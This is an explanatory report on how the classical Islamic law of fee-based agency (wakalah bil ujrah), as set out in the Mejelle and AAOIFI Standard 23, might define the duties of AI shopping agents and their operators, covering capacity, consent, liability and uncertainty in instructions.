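# Wakalah bil Ujrah, the Islamic Fee-Based Agency Contract, as a Model for AI Agents That Buy and Sell

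## The contract and the AI agents it is applied to

Wakalah is the contract of agency in Islamic law. One person, the principal (*muwakkil*), empowers another, the agent (*wakil*), to perform an act in his place, such as buying a house or collecting a debt. When the two agree on a fee (*ujrah*) for the work, the contract is called wakalah bil ujrah, or agency for a fee. Muslim jurists have written about agency for more than a thousand years, and much of their work concerns buying goods with another person's money, a task that software companies now sell AI agents to do.

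Suppose a user tells an app to find and buy a used laptop for at most $1,000. The app might overpay, miss a cracked hinge, favour a seller who pays the app's maker, or spend $1,050. The jurists have rules for each of these when the buyer is a human agent, but how far those rules can set the duties of software is an open question. Technology companies also call their products agents, so in this report "agent" alone means the wakil of the legal texts, and "AI purchasing agent" means software that uses a learned model to search, bargain, buy or sell for a user. Its operator is the company that offers it.

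### The four elements, and what a fee adds

The main modern text on the contract is Standard No. 23 of the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), a standard-setting body in Bahrain. IM Research's *Agency and the Act of an Uncommissioned Agent (Fodooli)* reproduces an English version, in which the four elements of agency are the form, the subject matter, the principal and the agent.

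The form of the contract is offer and acceptance, expressed in any way that local custom treats as a delegation. Speech, writing, a message or a gesture will do, so a request typed into an app is enough. The subject matter is the act that the principal delegates. The agent must know what the act is, though slight vagueness is allowed if it won't lead to a dispute. The principal must have the right to dispose of the property concerned, and Islamic law must permit the act. Buying a laptop meets these conditions. The principal must also have the legal capacity to make the contract personally, as an adult user spending her own money does.

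Standard 23 requires the agent to have full legal capacity (*ahliyya*), meaning the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them. It makes an exception for a child old enough to understand what he is doing, as long as the principal alone carries the commitments. The agent must also know that he is acting as an agent. The user, her request and the purchase fit the contract easily, but the app does not obviously fit the role of agent.

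AAOIFI's scholars class unpaid agency as a form of donation, and either side may end it at will. A fee brings in the rules of *ijarah*, or hire. The contract then binds both sides, so either party is liable if they end it without a good reason. The parties must also know the fee, or at least how it will be worked out. If nobody mentioned a fee, custom can supply one. A broker who never works for free can claim the usual rate, but a neighbour who offered to pick something up at the market can't charge for it afterwards. Paid or unpaid, the agent holds the principal's property as a trustee and is liable only for his own fault or breach.

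Islamic banks use the paid agency contract when they invest customers' money as their agent, and many operators of *takaful*, the Islamic form of mutual insurance, use it to manage the members' common fund.

### Where the rules come from

Sunni Islam has four surviving schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, each named after a jurist of the eighth or ninth century. They recognise one another as legitimate and start from the same scripture, but they constantly differ on detail. A rule's authority depends on its source. The Quran ranks highest, followed by the hadith, reports of what the Prophet said and did, some of which were transmitted more reliably than others. Jurists also appeal to consensus among themselves and, below that, to reasoning from analogy, custom, and likely benefit or harm. A modern standard has only the religious authority of its sources, and it has legal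 force only where a regulator or a contract adopts it.

In the appendix on the standard's religious basis, which IM Research also reproduces, AAOIFI's scholars cite a Quranic verse (18:19) about a group who wake in a cave and send one of their number to town with a silver coin to find out which food is good and lawful. They also cite a hadith in which the Prophet gives a man named Urwah al-Bariqi one dinar to buy a sheep. Both men are sent to buy something, and the man from the cave has to choose the food as well as bring it back.

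Nobody disputes that one person may buy for another, but the agent's detailed duties mostly rest on reasoning, and the schools disagree about them. AAOIFI, for example, bars an agent from acting for both sides of a sale. Its scholars follow the Hanafi school and the dominant Shafi'i opinion because, they say, this rule suits financial institutions best by guarding against self-bias and sham transactions. Since they chose between respectable opinions on grounds of prudence, a later body could choose differently without contradicting scripture.

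The other text that matters throughout is the Mejelle, the civil code that the Ottoman Empire issued in stages between 1869 and 1876. It largely codifies Hanafi law, and its Book XI, articles 1449 to 1530, covers agency. The English version, *Ottoman Civil Code*, follows C. A. Hooper's translation and opens with the drafting commission's report. The commissioners complained that too few judges could find their way through centuries of conflicting Hanafi opinions, and they wanted one book containing only accepted views. Where Hanafi authorities disagreed, the commissioners often took the view that suited the commerce of their day. For example, Abu Hanifa, the school's founder, had allowed withdrawal from an order for manufactured goods. Because people were by then ordering rifles and steamships this way, the commissioners instead followed his pupil Abu Yusuf, who did not allow withdrawal if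 the article matched its description.

The commissioners give the example of buying a house. Early jurists held that the buyer need inspect only one room, while later jurists required him to inspect them all. The commissioners denied that the rule had changed. They argued that the law had always required the buyer to know enough about what he was buying, and that seeing one room was no longer enough once builders stopped making every room to the same pattern. Anyone who applies a rule for human agents to software has to make the same kind of argument, establishing what the rule was for and whether the facts it relied on still hold.

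Neither the Mejelle nor AAOIFI's Standard 23 binds a California company that offers a shopping app. The Mejelle is mostly no longer in force, since Turkey replaced it in 1926 and Jordan in 1976. It is now used mainly as a compact, numbered statement of the Hanafi position. AAOIFI issued Standard 23 on 30 April 2005, drawing on several schools. Regulators in some countries, including Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, require Islamic banks to follow AAOIFI's standards, which serve as guidance elsewhere.

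The two share a maxim that contracts are judged by their intention and meaning rather than their wording. Under it, such a company cannot make its software a wakil by marketing it as an agent. Nor could it shed an agent's duties, if it otherwise had them, by calling the software a mere tool in its terms of service.

### What AI purchasing agents do at the end of 2026

Amazon's Alexa for Shopping is the largest product by number of users. More than 400 million customers used it in the twelve months to October 2026, according to company results reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). Much of what it does is advice. It writes buying guides, compares products side by side and summarises them on search pages, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). The 400 million therefore include people who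 only asked a question, so the figure is weak evidence of how many let it make a purchase for them.

Google's Universal Cart opened in the United States on 15 October 2026. It collects items from several retailers in one basket inside Search and the Gemini app and tracks price drops, according to Google's announcement, *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026). *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cart also takes the payment and that Canada, Australia and the UK are next. In November, Google made the Gemini app's task mode free in six countries. American users can also have it telephone businesses in all but five states and pay by card, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

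Two newer products come closer to the human agent described in the legal texts, because the user gives them a goal and leaves. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes software that runs on its own computer in the cloud, opens a browser, fills in forms, negotiates for the user and can help sell a car for a higher price. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse. A quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The count had passed 11 million by 9 November (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*), and Muse launched in the UK later that month. Muse is free for most users, and Meta intends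 to charge the sellers instead, which is an odd arrangement for an agent that acts for the buyer.

OpenAI's Dots also arrived in September, at first only for subscribers to the company's Pro plan (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the example of a Dot watching several websites for an apartment within the user's budget. In another example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. In the US a Dot can also check out through the ChatGPT Wallet payment feature.

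Of these agents, only Amazon's can complete a purchase without asking. With Dots, the user approves every purchase, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Muse needs a separate approval each time, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card, according to *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026). By contrast, a customer can tell Alexa for Shopping to buy a particular pair of headphones when they are 30% off. Amazon says the software checks the price regularly, then either alerts the customer or completes the order with the default payment method. Another Amazon feature, Buy for Me, handles the whole purchase of eligible products at other retailers using the customer's main address and credit card, according to the trade magazine Chain Store Age.

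These products mostly keep judgment and payment separate. Muse can spend days deciding which laptop to propose, but it cannot pay for it without being asked. Amazon's automatic purchase does pay without being asked, but it has little to judge because the customer has already picked the item and the price. A human agent in the Mejelle goes out with the money and both chooses and pays. An AI purchasing agent that did the same with the $1,000 would go somewhat further than the usual setup of December 2026.

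The law of agency also covers the cautious versions. Under Standard 23, a principal can appoint an agent with immediate effect but require him to get consent before he disposes of anything, which is roughly what the approval button at checkout does. The Mejelle gives the example of an owner who appoints a man to sell a horse only if a certain merchant comes to town, and an order to buy headphones when the price falls by 30% has the same structure.

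The law of agency still matters when a user approves each order, because most of an agent's duties concern the search that comes before approval. With approval, she is arguably the buyer and the software has only prepared the paperwork. Approval does remove some risks, such as a charge she never expected. But it protects her only as far as she checks, and she may miss a mistake like the one in GeekRadar's example, an order with the right price and the wrong shoe size. The screen also shows her only the result of the search. A user who approves a $940 laptop doesn't see the equally good one at $780 that the software passed over, and she can't tell whether it missed that laptop, misjudged it or had a reason to prefer the other seller.

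It is uncertain how much people buy through AI agents, since those reporting on it have a commercial interest. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in late October that few customers were yet doing much shopping through outside agents, because the experience was "still not great". Amazon had blocked Muse from its site about a month earlier, and Constantin's report on Alexa for Shopping makes clear that Jassy wants it to be the main agent people use there. Zuckerberg has the opposite interest. The two accounts are still compatible, because Muse purchases could be a very small share of what Amazon sells even though they ran high enough in the first week that Meta had to ask its payment partner, Stripe, to raise credit limits.

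### Valid in Islamic law, or a good model?

People who discuss wakalah and AI together tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether a purchase by software is valid in Islamic law. This matters to an observant Muslim who wants to know if the laptop is properly hers, and to an Islamic bank whose scholars must approve its products. Legal texts and the rulings of qualified scholars settle it, and the obvious obstacles are the requirements that an agent have capacity and awareness. Even if the software clearly fails these requirements, the sale might still be valid, because a scholar could hold that the software was never an agent and that the user bought the laptop herself, with an elaborate tool.

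The other question is whether the contract's duties, refined over centuries of disputes between buyers, sellers and go-betweens, are sensible ones to impose on AI purchasing agents anywhere, for users of any belief. The answer depends less on scholars' rulings than on evidence about whether the duties protect the user, whether a trained AI system can carry them out, and whether anybody can check that it has.

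The answers can differ. A sale may be valid even if the software steered the user to whichever seller paid its operator the most. Even if every school denied that software can be a wakil, a legislature with no interest in Islamic law could still adopt the rule against acting for both sides and apply it to operators.

Looking at the reason behind each rule helps answer the template question. Any buyer can share the fear of self-bias. The requirement that the agent avoid forbidden goods and lending at interest comes from religious law, so a Muslim user will want her software to respect it, but other users have no reason to ask for it. Some rules have both kinds of support. AAOIFI does not let an agent guarantee the outcome in the same contract that appoints him because, its scholars argue, a guarantee contradicts his position as a trustee and raises a suspicion of *riba*, or usury. Only the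 trusteeship argument has some force for a user who sees nothing wrong with interest.

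## Deciding who the agent is: the software, its operator or neither

A user who asks an app to buy her a laptop may have appointed the app, the company that runs it, or nobody as her agent. This matters because only an agent owes an agent's duties. If the app is just a tool, nobody had a duty to choose the $780 laptop over the $940 one. The rules on legal capacity eliminate some of these possibilities.

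### Who may be an agent

Under Islamic law, a person's capacity to make contracts depends on age and understanding. A child under about seven can't make contracts. An older child counts as discerning (*mumayyiz*) and can make some, and a sane adult can make them all. Every school requires an agent to be of sound mind, but the schools disagree about whether a discerning child can be one.

*The Legal Enforceability of Contracts made by Electronic Agents under Islamic Law* (Almajid, 2010) describes two positions on whether a child can be an agent. Most jurists say he can't, reasoning that someone who can't yet act for himself shouldn't act for others. The Hanafis allow it, even without his guardian's permission, because they think an agent only has to carry out what the principal wants, and a child who understands the errand can do that. The Mejelle follows the Hanafis. Under Article 1458, an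 agent must have a sound mind and understanding but needn't have reached puberty, and the rights under a contract that a child makes as agent belong to the principal. AAOIFI's exception for a discerning child is similar. When Almajid was writing, Saudi courts took the stricter view and treated a child's acts as an agent as invalid even if the principal later approved them.

Article 943 of the Mejelle defines "understanding" fairly precisely. A child has it if he knows that a seller gives up the thing sold and a buyer gains it, and if he can tell a small overcharge from a gross one, such as being cheated of five in ten. The definition does not concern the child's inner life, so if the classical rules on capacity have room for software anywhere, it is here. Current AI purchasing agents could answer questions that test this understanding, although a system that can explain an overcharge may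 still pay one.

Standard 23's other condition, that the agent must know he is an agent, follows from the need for acceptance, since nobody can accept a task he hasn't heard of. Under the Mejelle, a man who says nothing and does the job has accepted, while one who declines and then does it anyway has acted without authority. An AI purchasing agent receives its appointment as text and can tell a seller that it is buying for someone else. It therefore knows of its appointment if knowing means having the information and acting on it. No one can at present show that it knows in the sense of being conscious of having taken on a task. A human agent knows in both senses, so the jurists never had to say which one the rule requires.

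### Holding rights and exercising them

*Ahliyya*, or legal capacity, comes in two forms. *Ahliyyat al-wujub* is the capacity to have rights and duties, and *ahliyyat al-ada* is the capacity to exercise them by one's own acts. A baby who inherits a house owns it because she has ahliyyat al-wujub from birth. She can't sell it or rent it out herself because she has no ahliyyat al-ada, so a guardian acts for her. A discerning child has limited capacity to act, and a sane adult has full capacity.

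Jurists also attach rights and debts to a person's *dhimma*, which the modern Syrian jurist al-Zarqa describes as a container that the law presumes in a person to hold everything he owes. Most jurists give every human being a dhimma at birth. Al-Qarafi, a Maliki of the thirteenth century, gave one only to sane adults, and so had to accept that a discerning child could perform a valid act without a dhimma. Almajid thinks al-Qarafi was wrong to call this the majority opinion, but al-Qarafi's view is still rare classical authority for separating the capacity to perform valid legal acts from the capacity to owe.

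A dhimma holds religious duties as well as financial ones. It includes prayer, alms and other duties owed to God because, in Muslim belief, human beings are God's deputies on earth and have a dhimma so that they can carry out that role. Western legal personality is narrower. It carries no religious duties, and a legislature can grant it to a company by statute.

Even so, classical law came close to giving a dhimma to a thing. A *waqf* is an endowment, property set aside permanently for a cause such as a mosque. If its administrator bought something for the endowment and lost his post before paying, the seller claimed payment from the next administrator. A lease normally ended when either party died, but a lease made by the administrator continued after his death. Al-Zarqa and the Egyptian jurist al-Sanhuri inferred that these debts and leases belonged to the endowment, and that it must therefore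 have its own dhimma. Others, mostly Hanafis, replied that no classical text says an endowment has one.

Saudi legislation has since settled the practical question. The *Civil Transactions Law* (2023, translated by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers) lists endowments, companies and any other entity the law grants that status as legal persons. It also requires every legal person to have a representative to express its will. A future Saudi statute could add software to the list, but under the present general rule the software would need its own representative, which would defeat the purpose of appointing it as an agent.

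### Almajid's case against software, and his way round it

Almajid's doctoral thesis at the University of Central Lancashire examines whether contracts made by software could be valid in Saudi Arabia, where the legal system is based on Islamic law. Much of the thesis argues that they could not.

If most schools hold that a twelve-year-old lacks the capacity to be an agent, they are unlikely to accept a program. Consent is also a problem, because a program can't agree to its own appointment and the user has neither made nor accepted any offer in a sale whose terms she may not know. Almajid thinks her ignorance may also make the sale too uncertain to be valid. He finds that even if an endowment has a dhimma, this doesn't help the case for software, because endowments and companies only hold rights, while people buy and sell for them. Software would need the capacity to perform acts itself,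 which the jurists had never given to anything but a human being. Finally, a human agent who exceeds his instructions is personally liable, which a program can't be.

Almajid then argues the other side. In August 2008 he interviewed Alalayli, a professor at King Saud University, who argued that jurists required agents to be sane adults only to make sure they were competent, so competent software meets the purpose of the condition. Almajid himself adds that neither the Quran nor the hadith contains the condition. He also answers the objection that only human beings have capacity and loyalty. Children are human too, he argues, yet most schools of Islamic law bar them from being agents, so the rule must be about competence.

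That last step doesn't work. The exclusion of children shows that being human is not enough to make someone an agent, but not that it is unnecessary, since a rule can require an agent to be both human and competent. The Hanafi rule seems to require both. It lowers the standard of competence to that of a child but still covers only humans.

The argument that scripture does not state the capacity rule is sounder, but it proves less than Almajid needs. It shows only that jurists are free to change the rule if they find a good reason. Most of an agent's duties rest on the same kind of juristic reasoning as the capacity rule, so if jurists could drop a condition merely because no verse lays it down, they could also drop much of what protects the laptop buyer.

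Almajid's reason is the public interest (*maslaha*), which has justified exceptions before. The Quran lists eight groups who may receive alms, including people whose goodwill the early Muslims wanted to win. The caliph Umar stopped paying that group once the community was strong enough to do without them. Jurists likewise require goods to exist at the time of sale but let a buyer order goods not yet made, because trade needed it. Almajid concludes that if the public interest could give endowments the capacity to hold rights, it could give software the capacity to act, since business clearly benefits. Alalayli accepted that under such an exception, the rules making agents liable would not apply to the software.

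This arrangement is bad for the user. Someone who sells to an endowment can recover his money from its land and rents, but software owns nothing. An exception that lets software bind the user and also lifts its liability would give it an agent's powers without an agent's responsibilities. The thesis doesn't address this gap because its chapter on agency covers only two parties, the user and her program. (Almajid calls the user the "operator", which can mislead a modern reader.) With a product like Muse, there is also a company between them, which built the service, runs it on its own computers and has money.

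### What scholars have concluded since 2024

The newer literature on Islamic law and AI is less adventurous than Almajid's thesis, and most of it repeats the view in Sitiris and Busari's *The Legal Capacity (Al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective* (2024). *Artificial Intelligence as a Digital Wakil* (Harman, Zainal and colleagues, 2025) reports Sitiris and Busari's view that AI cannot enter an agency contract independently because it has neither intellect nor the moral accountability that goes with a dhimma.

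Harman and colleagues call AI a "digital wakil", or agent. Their examples include Wahed Invest, which screens investments for compliance with Islamic law and builds portfolios for its customers. They argue that such a system may fill the role of an agent if humans supervise it, its methods are transparent, and the institution that deploys it takes full responsibility. They also call the AI a smart tool. The two descriptions are compatible only if "wakil" refers to the work the AI does and the institution is the actual agent.

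The usual Arabic term for such software, *al-wakil al-dhaki* (the smart wakil), contains this ambiguity. *The Impact of Contracting through an Intelligent Agent*, an Iraqi study by Salih, examines what happens to a buyer's rights to cancel, such as the right to reject goods on first seeing them, when an algorithm does the contracting. Salih is worried about purchases in which no human has accurately perceived the goods. This worry applies whatever the software is called, because everyone on the buyer's side, including the software, may have seen only the seller's photographs of the laptop.

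Two studies from Universiti Malaya compare AI to a child. In the earlier one, *A Preliminary Study on Shariah Issues Related to Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Zulkepli (2025) asks whether AI resembles a child who needs a guardian to make contracts. Zulkepli reports that most scholars deny AI any free choice, because everything it does follows from algorithms and from instructions programmed at the start. This describes an order to buy headphones at 30% off fairly well, but it fits a learned model less well, because nobody wrote the rule by which such a model prefers one used laptop to another. Its developers trained it on many examples and found out by testing what it tended to prefer. They never decided on that laptop, so if they are responsible for the result, as they may well be, it is because they made the system and put it to work.

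The later study, *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* (Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, 2026), rejects the comparison between AI and a child as an oversimplification, on the grounds that a child is a human subject developing toward full responsibility and AI is not. The point about development is weak, because the Saudi Civil Transactions Law gives an adult with a mental impairment short of total incapacity the same standing as a discerning child, and that adult may never acquire more. The difference that matters is that the child and the adult are both people and AI is not.

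Zulkepli and colleagues conclude that AI is a tool, and attribute its acts to the human being who "designs, owns, or uses it". In an Islamic bank, the designer, owner and user may all be the bank, which is often already the customer's agent under an explicit contract. With a shopping app, one company may have trained the model and another may run the app, while the customer uses it. Attributing the software's acts to whoever designs, owns or uses it therefore leaves open whether the customer has an agent at all.

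Zulkepli and colleagues found no Shariah standard devoted to AI in Islamic finance. Existing standards assume that anyone making a contract is a person or a legal entity. Malaysia's central bank states this explicitly in its rules for *tawarruq*, a way of raising cash through commodity sales.

### Could the software itself be the agent?

The best case for treating the software as the agent combines points that Almajid and his successors treat separately. The Hanafis accept an agent who isn't an adult and assign the contract's rights directly to the principal. The Mejelle defines understanding by what the child can tell apart, and al-Qarafi lets someone act without a dhimma. Together, these positions would mean that if the app finds a private seller, negotiates the price down to $930 and pays, the sale is complete between buyer and seller. Ownership passes to the user, as it would if the user's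 twelve-year-old nephew had done the buying.

A problem arises when the user has a complaint, for example that the app passed over a better machine for no good reason. The nephew has a dhimma, on the majority view, and may have savings. Under the Mejelle, a child who destroys another person's goods must pay for them out of his own property, but can wait if he has none yet. An app has no savings and will not have any unless a legislature arranges it.

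It is also hard to say what the laptop buyer appointed. The same trained model may be serving millions of people at once, including laptop sellers. The operator can replace it overnight with a version that negotiates differently, and the running copy that made the purchase may cease to exist when the task is done. Agency law assumes that the agent who accepts an appointment is the same one who later accounts for it. This is so obvious for human agents that no jurist made it a condition.

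Operators, on the other hand, might find the idea convenient. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin recounts the Canadian case of Moffatt v Air Canada, in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it told people. The tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Gilbert + Tobin also cites a Canadian commentator, Mortimer, who fears that companies would use AI systems with legal personality as scapegoats. Alalayli's proposal would make that easy, because it gives the software authority without applying the liability rules to it.

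### The software as messenger or tool

If the app isn't an agent, its closest equivalent in the classical books is the messenger (*rasul*). Article 1450 of the Mejelle defines messengership as one person passing information to another through a third person who is not a party to the business. The messenger does not make the contract himself, and the rights under it belong to whoever sent him.

In one example in Article 1454, a man sends someone to tell a horse-dealer that he would like a certain horse. The dealer names a price, says that he has sold the horse, and hands it over for delivery. When the man accepts, a sale is formed between him and the dealer, and the go-between is only a messenger. A servant who collects a fixed weight of meat every day from a butcher with whom his master has an arrangement is also a messenger. Under Article 1455, a servant who buys goods from a merchant on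 his master's orders is an agent, but a servant who only fetches goods that his master has already bought is a messenger.

The distinction depends on who makes the bargain, and today's products fall on both sides of it. Alexa for Shopping's automatic purchase is close to the butcher's standing order. The customer has chosen the headphones and the price, and the software only waits for that price and passes on the order. This makes it much like a letter, and the Mejelle holds elsewhere that writing is as good as speech.

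The buyer in the horse-dealer's yard already had a certain horse in mind, but the laptop user has asked only for a used machine at up to $1,000, and the app chooses the model, condition, seller and price. If the app reads four hundred listings, picks one and haggles over it, it hasn't carried a message from the user to that seller, because she didn't know the seller existed. If it then buys without asking her, it has done what the servant in Article 1455 does when he acts as an agent.

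A purchase that the user approves at checkout is a mixed case. When Muse shows her a $940 laptop and she taps to accept, the sale looks like the one at the horse-dealer's, because an offer is brought back to her and she accepts it herself. The search that produced the offer is different, because a messenger may owe her an accurate report of what the dealer said, but he doesn't owe her a good choice of dealer.

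Whether the app is classed as an agent or a messenger makes little difference to the user's dealings with the seller. Under Article 1461, if an agent buys in his principal's name, the rights under the contract belong to the principal and the agent's position resembles a messenger's. An app that orders in the user's name, to her address and on her card, is buying in this way, so the right to demand delivery or return a faulty machine is hers. The classification affects only her position towards the people behind the app.

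Treating the software as a tool is simpler than treating it as a messenger, and recent scholars like the idea because it keeps a human being responsible. Its weak point is consent. A human agent knows what he is buying and agrees to it, as does a user who orders for herself. When an app chooses and pays for a laptop without asking, the user has agreed only to buy some laptop, and no one has agreed to buy that particular one. Almajid raised this objection, and calling the software a tool doesn't answer it, because the more the software decides, the less of the decision can be attributed to the user.

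### What Saudi and common law do

Saudi Arabia dealt with this difficulty by statute. Article 11 of its *Electronic Transactions Law* (2007) allows automated systems to conclude contracts and makes those contracts valid even if no human directly intervened. The Civil Transactions Law of 2023 defines consent as the shared intent of parties with legal capacity, but it leaves special provisions like this one in force.

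Almajid reads Article 11 as a sign that Saudi lawmakers regard software as an agent. In his translation, the systems "represent" the contracting parties, which he takes to be the language of agency. The English text on CYRILLA, a database of digital law, uses a looser phrase, saying that they carry out tasks "on behalf of" the parties. Article 12 also counts against his reading, because its list of the ways a person can be the source of an electronic record separates an automated system from another person acting on his behalf. More likely, the law makes the contract binding without settling whether anybody was an agent. On that reading, an honest seller has the binding contract he needs, and the user has a valid purchase, but nobody owed her a careful search.

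The second paragraph of Article 11 allows a system to make a contract with a person only if that person knows, or is presumed to know, that the other side is automated. If the app messages a student who is selling her old laptop and she reasonably thinks she is chatting with another student, the sale may fail in Saudi Arabia for that reason alone. The Mejelle's chapters on agency have no such rule, because the old law didn't need to protect sellers from mistaking software for a person. They let an agent buy without mentioning that he has a principal, and the seller can then demand the price from the agent.

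Common law has reached much the same conclusion through precedent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US law, requires an agent to be a person, meaning someone or something that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Its commentary says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in unexpected ways. Common law is as lenient about competence as the Hanafis, since a child can be an agent in a transaction that would not bind him if he made it for himself. Two unrelated legal traditions thus require little understanding of an agent but still require the agent to be a person. This is some evidence that the requirement of personhood serves a separate purpose, presumably to ensure that there is somebody to sue.

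Courts will find it harder to treat learned models as tools than they have with earlier software. Gilbert + Tobin describe the Singapore case of Quoine v B2C2, which arose when a fault cut a cryptocurrency platform off from market data and trading programs dealt with one another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the platform, cancelled the trades. It argued that human traders would have spotted the mistake, and that the programs' owners should be treated as if they had spotted it too. The courts rejected this argument because the programs were deterministic and did exactly what their programmer had told them, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. When a learned model picks a used laptop, no programmer has had any thought about that laptop. A court looking for the thinking behind the purchase would find the user's vague request and the developers' general intention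 that the product should work.

Gilbert + Tobin set out two proposals for such cases. Lauren Scholz, a legal scholar, would treat algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them, so that courts could apply the rules of agency without pretending that a program is a person. Another writer, Oliver, thinks the law can do without agency. He argues that anyone who sets an AI program to work has made an open offer to contract on whatever terms the program reaches. This settles whether the user is bound to the seller more simply than Scholz's proposal does, but it leaves the user with the whole risk of a bad choice. Such an open offer could also be challenged under Islamic law for excessive uncertainty. A United Nations model law on automated contracting would release the user from an action the user could not reasonably have expected, if the seller knew or ought to have known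 that the action was unexpected.

### The operator as the agent

The company that offers the app is the remaining candidate. It has few of the problems that rule out the software, since a company can hold property, enter into contracts and appear in court. Some writers still deny that companies have a dhimma of their own, but Islamic banks have long acted as paid agents for the customers whose money they invest, which assumes that companies have one. An operator also meets the conditions of acceptance and awareness, at least in general terms. It advertises that it will shop for people, takes the user's request and starts work, which counts as acceptance under the Mejelle.

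The operator's staff will never hear of her laptop, just as the directors of a large brokerage never hear of the orders their clerks handle. The operator's position is simpler than the brokerage's in one respect. The Mejelle forbids an agent to appoint another agent in his place unless the principal has allowed it or has told him to act as he thinks fit. Using a clerk might count as appointing another agent, because a clerk is another person, but an operator that uses a program is still doing the job itself, with equipment. The rule could apply if the operator passed the request on to another company's shopping service. The operator would then need the user's permission, and the second company would become her agent directly.

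Whether the operator is the agent depends on who makes the selection and who controls how it is made. Operators will object that they merely rent out software and the customer does her own shopping with it. Their terms of service may say so, but under an established maxim, contracts follow their meaning rather than their wording. The customer types one sentence, while the operator chooses the model, writes its standing instructions, decides which shops it can search, changes it at will, and in Meta's case plans to collect its money from sellers. Unlike a car-hire firm, which has no say in where its customers drive, the operator has a great deal of say in which laptop the customer gets.

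A more serious objection is that nobody at the company intended to buy this laptop, so there is still a gap in consent. That is true, and a rule like Saudi Arabia's Article 11 may be the only clean way to close it. But the gap affects only the validity of the sale. The operator's duties to the user arise from the job it agreed to do for her, and they were in force before it had found any laptop. If it searched badly, it has failed her even if the sale is void, though what it should then have to pay is a separate question.

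This answer also distinguishes between products that are all sold as "agents". For the headphones at 30% off, the operator has done little more than pass on an order and is close to a messenger. For a laptop that its system found and chose, the operator is an agent, and the user's approval of the purchase doesn't change what it did beforehand. There is no agent if the software has no operator, as when a user downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published), runs it on her own computer and gives it her card number. She has written the instructions and chosen which sites it may visit, and no company has undertaken to do anything for her. In this case, the scholars who call AI a tool are right. She bought the laptop herself, and if it was a bad choice, she can complain only to the seller.

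## Writing the instruction: how much uncertainty is allowed

The instruction "Find me a used laptop for at most $1,000" leaves out the brand, screen size, condition, type of seller and deadline. No instruction covers everything, so the jurists had to decide how much a principal may leave out. Designers of AI purchasing agents face nearly the same problem when they decide whether the software should go ahead or ask the user a question.

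### Gharar in the sale and in the appointment

*Gharar* is uncertainty about the object, price or terms of a contract. The Quran forbids usury, but the ban on gharar comes from hadith. One well-known hadith forbids gharar sales in general, and others forbid particular bargains. Almajid gives the examples of *mulamasa*, in which a buyer takes a garment after touching it but without turning it over, and *munabadha*, in which two men exchange garments by throwing them to each other without looking. Another hadith forbids the sale of fruit before it is clearly in good condition.

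Jurists say such bargains are banned because they cause quarrels. Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century Hanbali jurist, compared them to gambling. Someone who sells an animal that has strayed has to accept far less than it is worth. If the buyer finds the animal, he gains at the seller's expense. If he doesn't, the seller keeps the money and the buyer gets nothing.

Almost every sale involves some uncertainty (gharar), so the jurists tolerate it when it is slight. A customer may buy a lined coat without seeing the lining, and a tenant may rent a house for a month without knowing whether the month has thirty days or thirty-one. Excessive gharar voids a contract, as in the sale of fish still in the sea, a sale with no known price, or a debt that falls due whenever a certain person happens to arrive. No formula separates slight from excessive gharar. Almajid describes the excessive kind as uncertainty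 so dominant that it characterises the whole contract, which leaves judges wide discretion.

Some jurists also use a narrower term, *jahala*, for ignorance about the features of something that exists. Both sides may know the stray animal well, but its sale is still gharar because the seller can't deliver it. With a used laptop, the uncertainty is mostly jahala, because the laptop exists and will probably arrive, but its battery may be worn out.

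Uncertainty can affect the appointment as well as the sale. If the user asks only for "something to study with", her agent doesn't know what she wants. If she names an exact model and the agent buys an untested one from a job lot, the instruction was clear, but neither of them knows what she has bought. There is reason to be more lenient about uncertainty in the appointment, since an agent in doubt can ask her before any seller is involved. AAOIFI's Standard 23 allows slight vagueness in the appointment that won't lead to a dispute, as well as uncertainty that is only temporary.

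### What the principal has to say

Under Article 1468 of the Mejelle, the principal must name the kind of thing he wants. If that kind comes in several sorts, he must also name the sort or the price. An order for cloth or for striped cloth is void, but an order for striped Damascus cloth, or for striped cloth at a stated number of piastres a roll, is valid.

A price can replace the sort because it rules out most of the alternatives. Other articles apply this idea to particular goods. To order a house, the principal must give the district and the price. For a pearl or a ruby he must give the price, and for corn the quantity or the amount to spend. An order for rice needs nothing more, and the agent may buy any sort on sale in the market. In general, the principal must say more when the goods vary more in value. The exception is a horse, which he can order without saying anything else, although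 horses vary a great deal.

This is probably because the agent has other clues. Under Article 1478, the principal needn't specify quality, but the purchase must suit his position. If a man who hires out horses asks for one and the agent buys an Arab horse for 20,000 piastres, the agent has bought it for himself. Custom and season also help show what the principal wants. "Milk" means the milk that people in the district normally use. A goat-hair cloak ordered in spring is for the coming summer, and if the agent buys one after the season has passed, he keeps it. If the order is for cloth to make a cloak, the agent must buy enough to make one.

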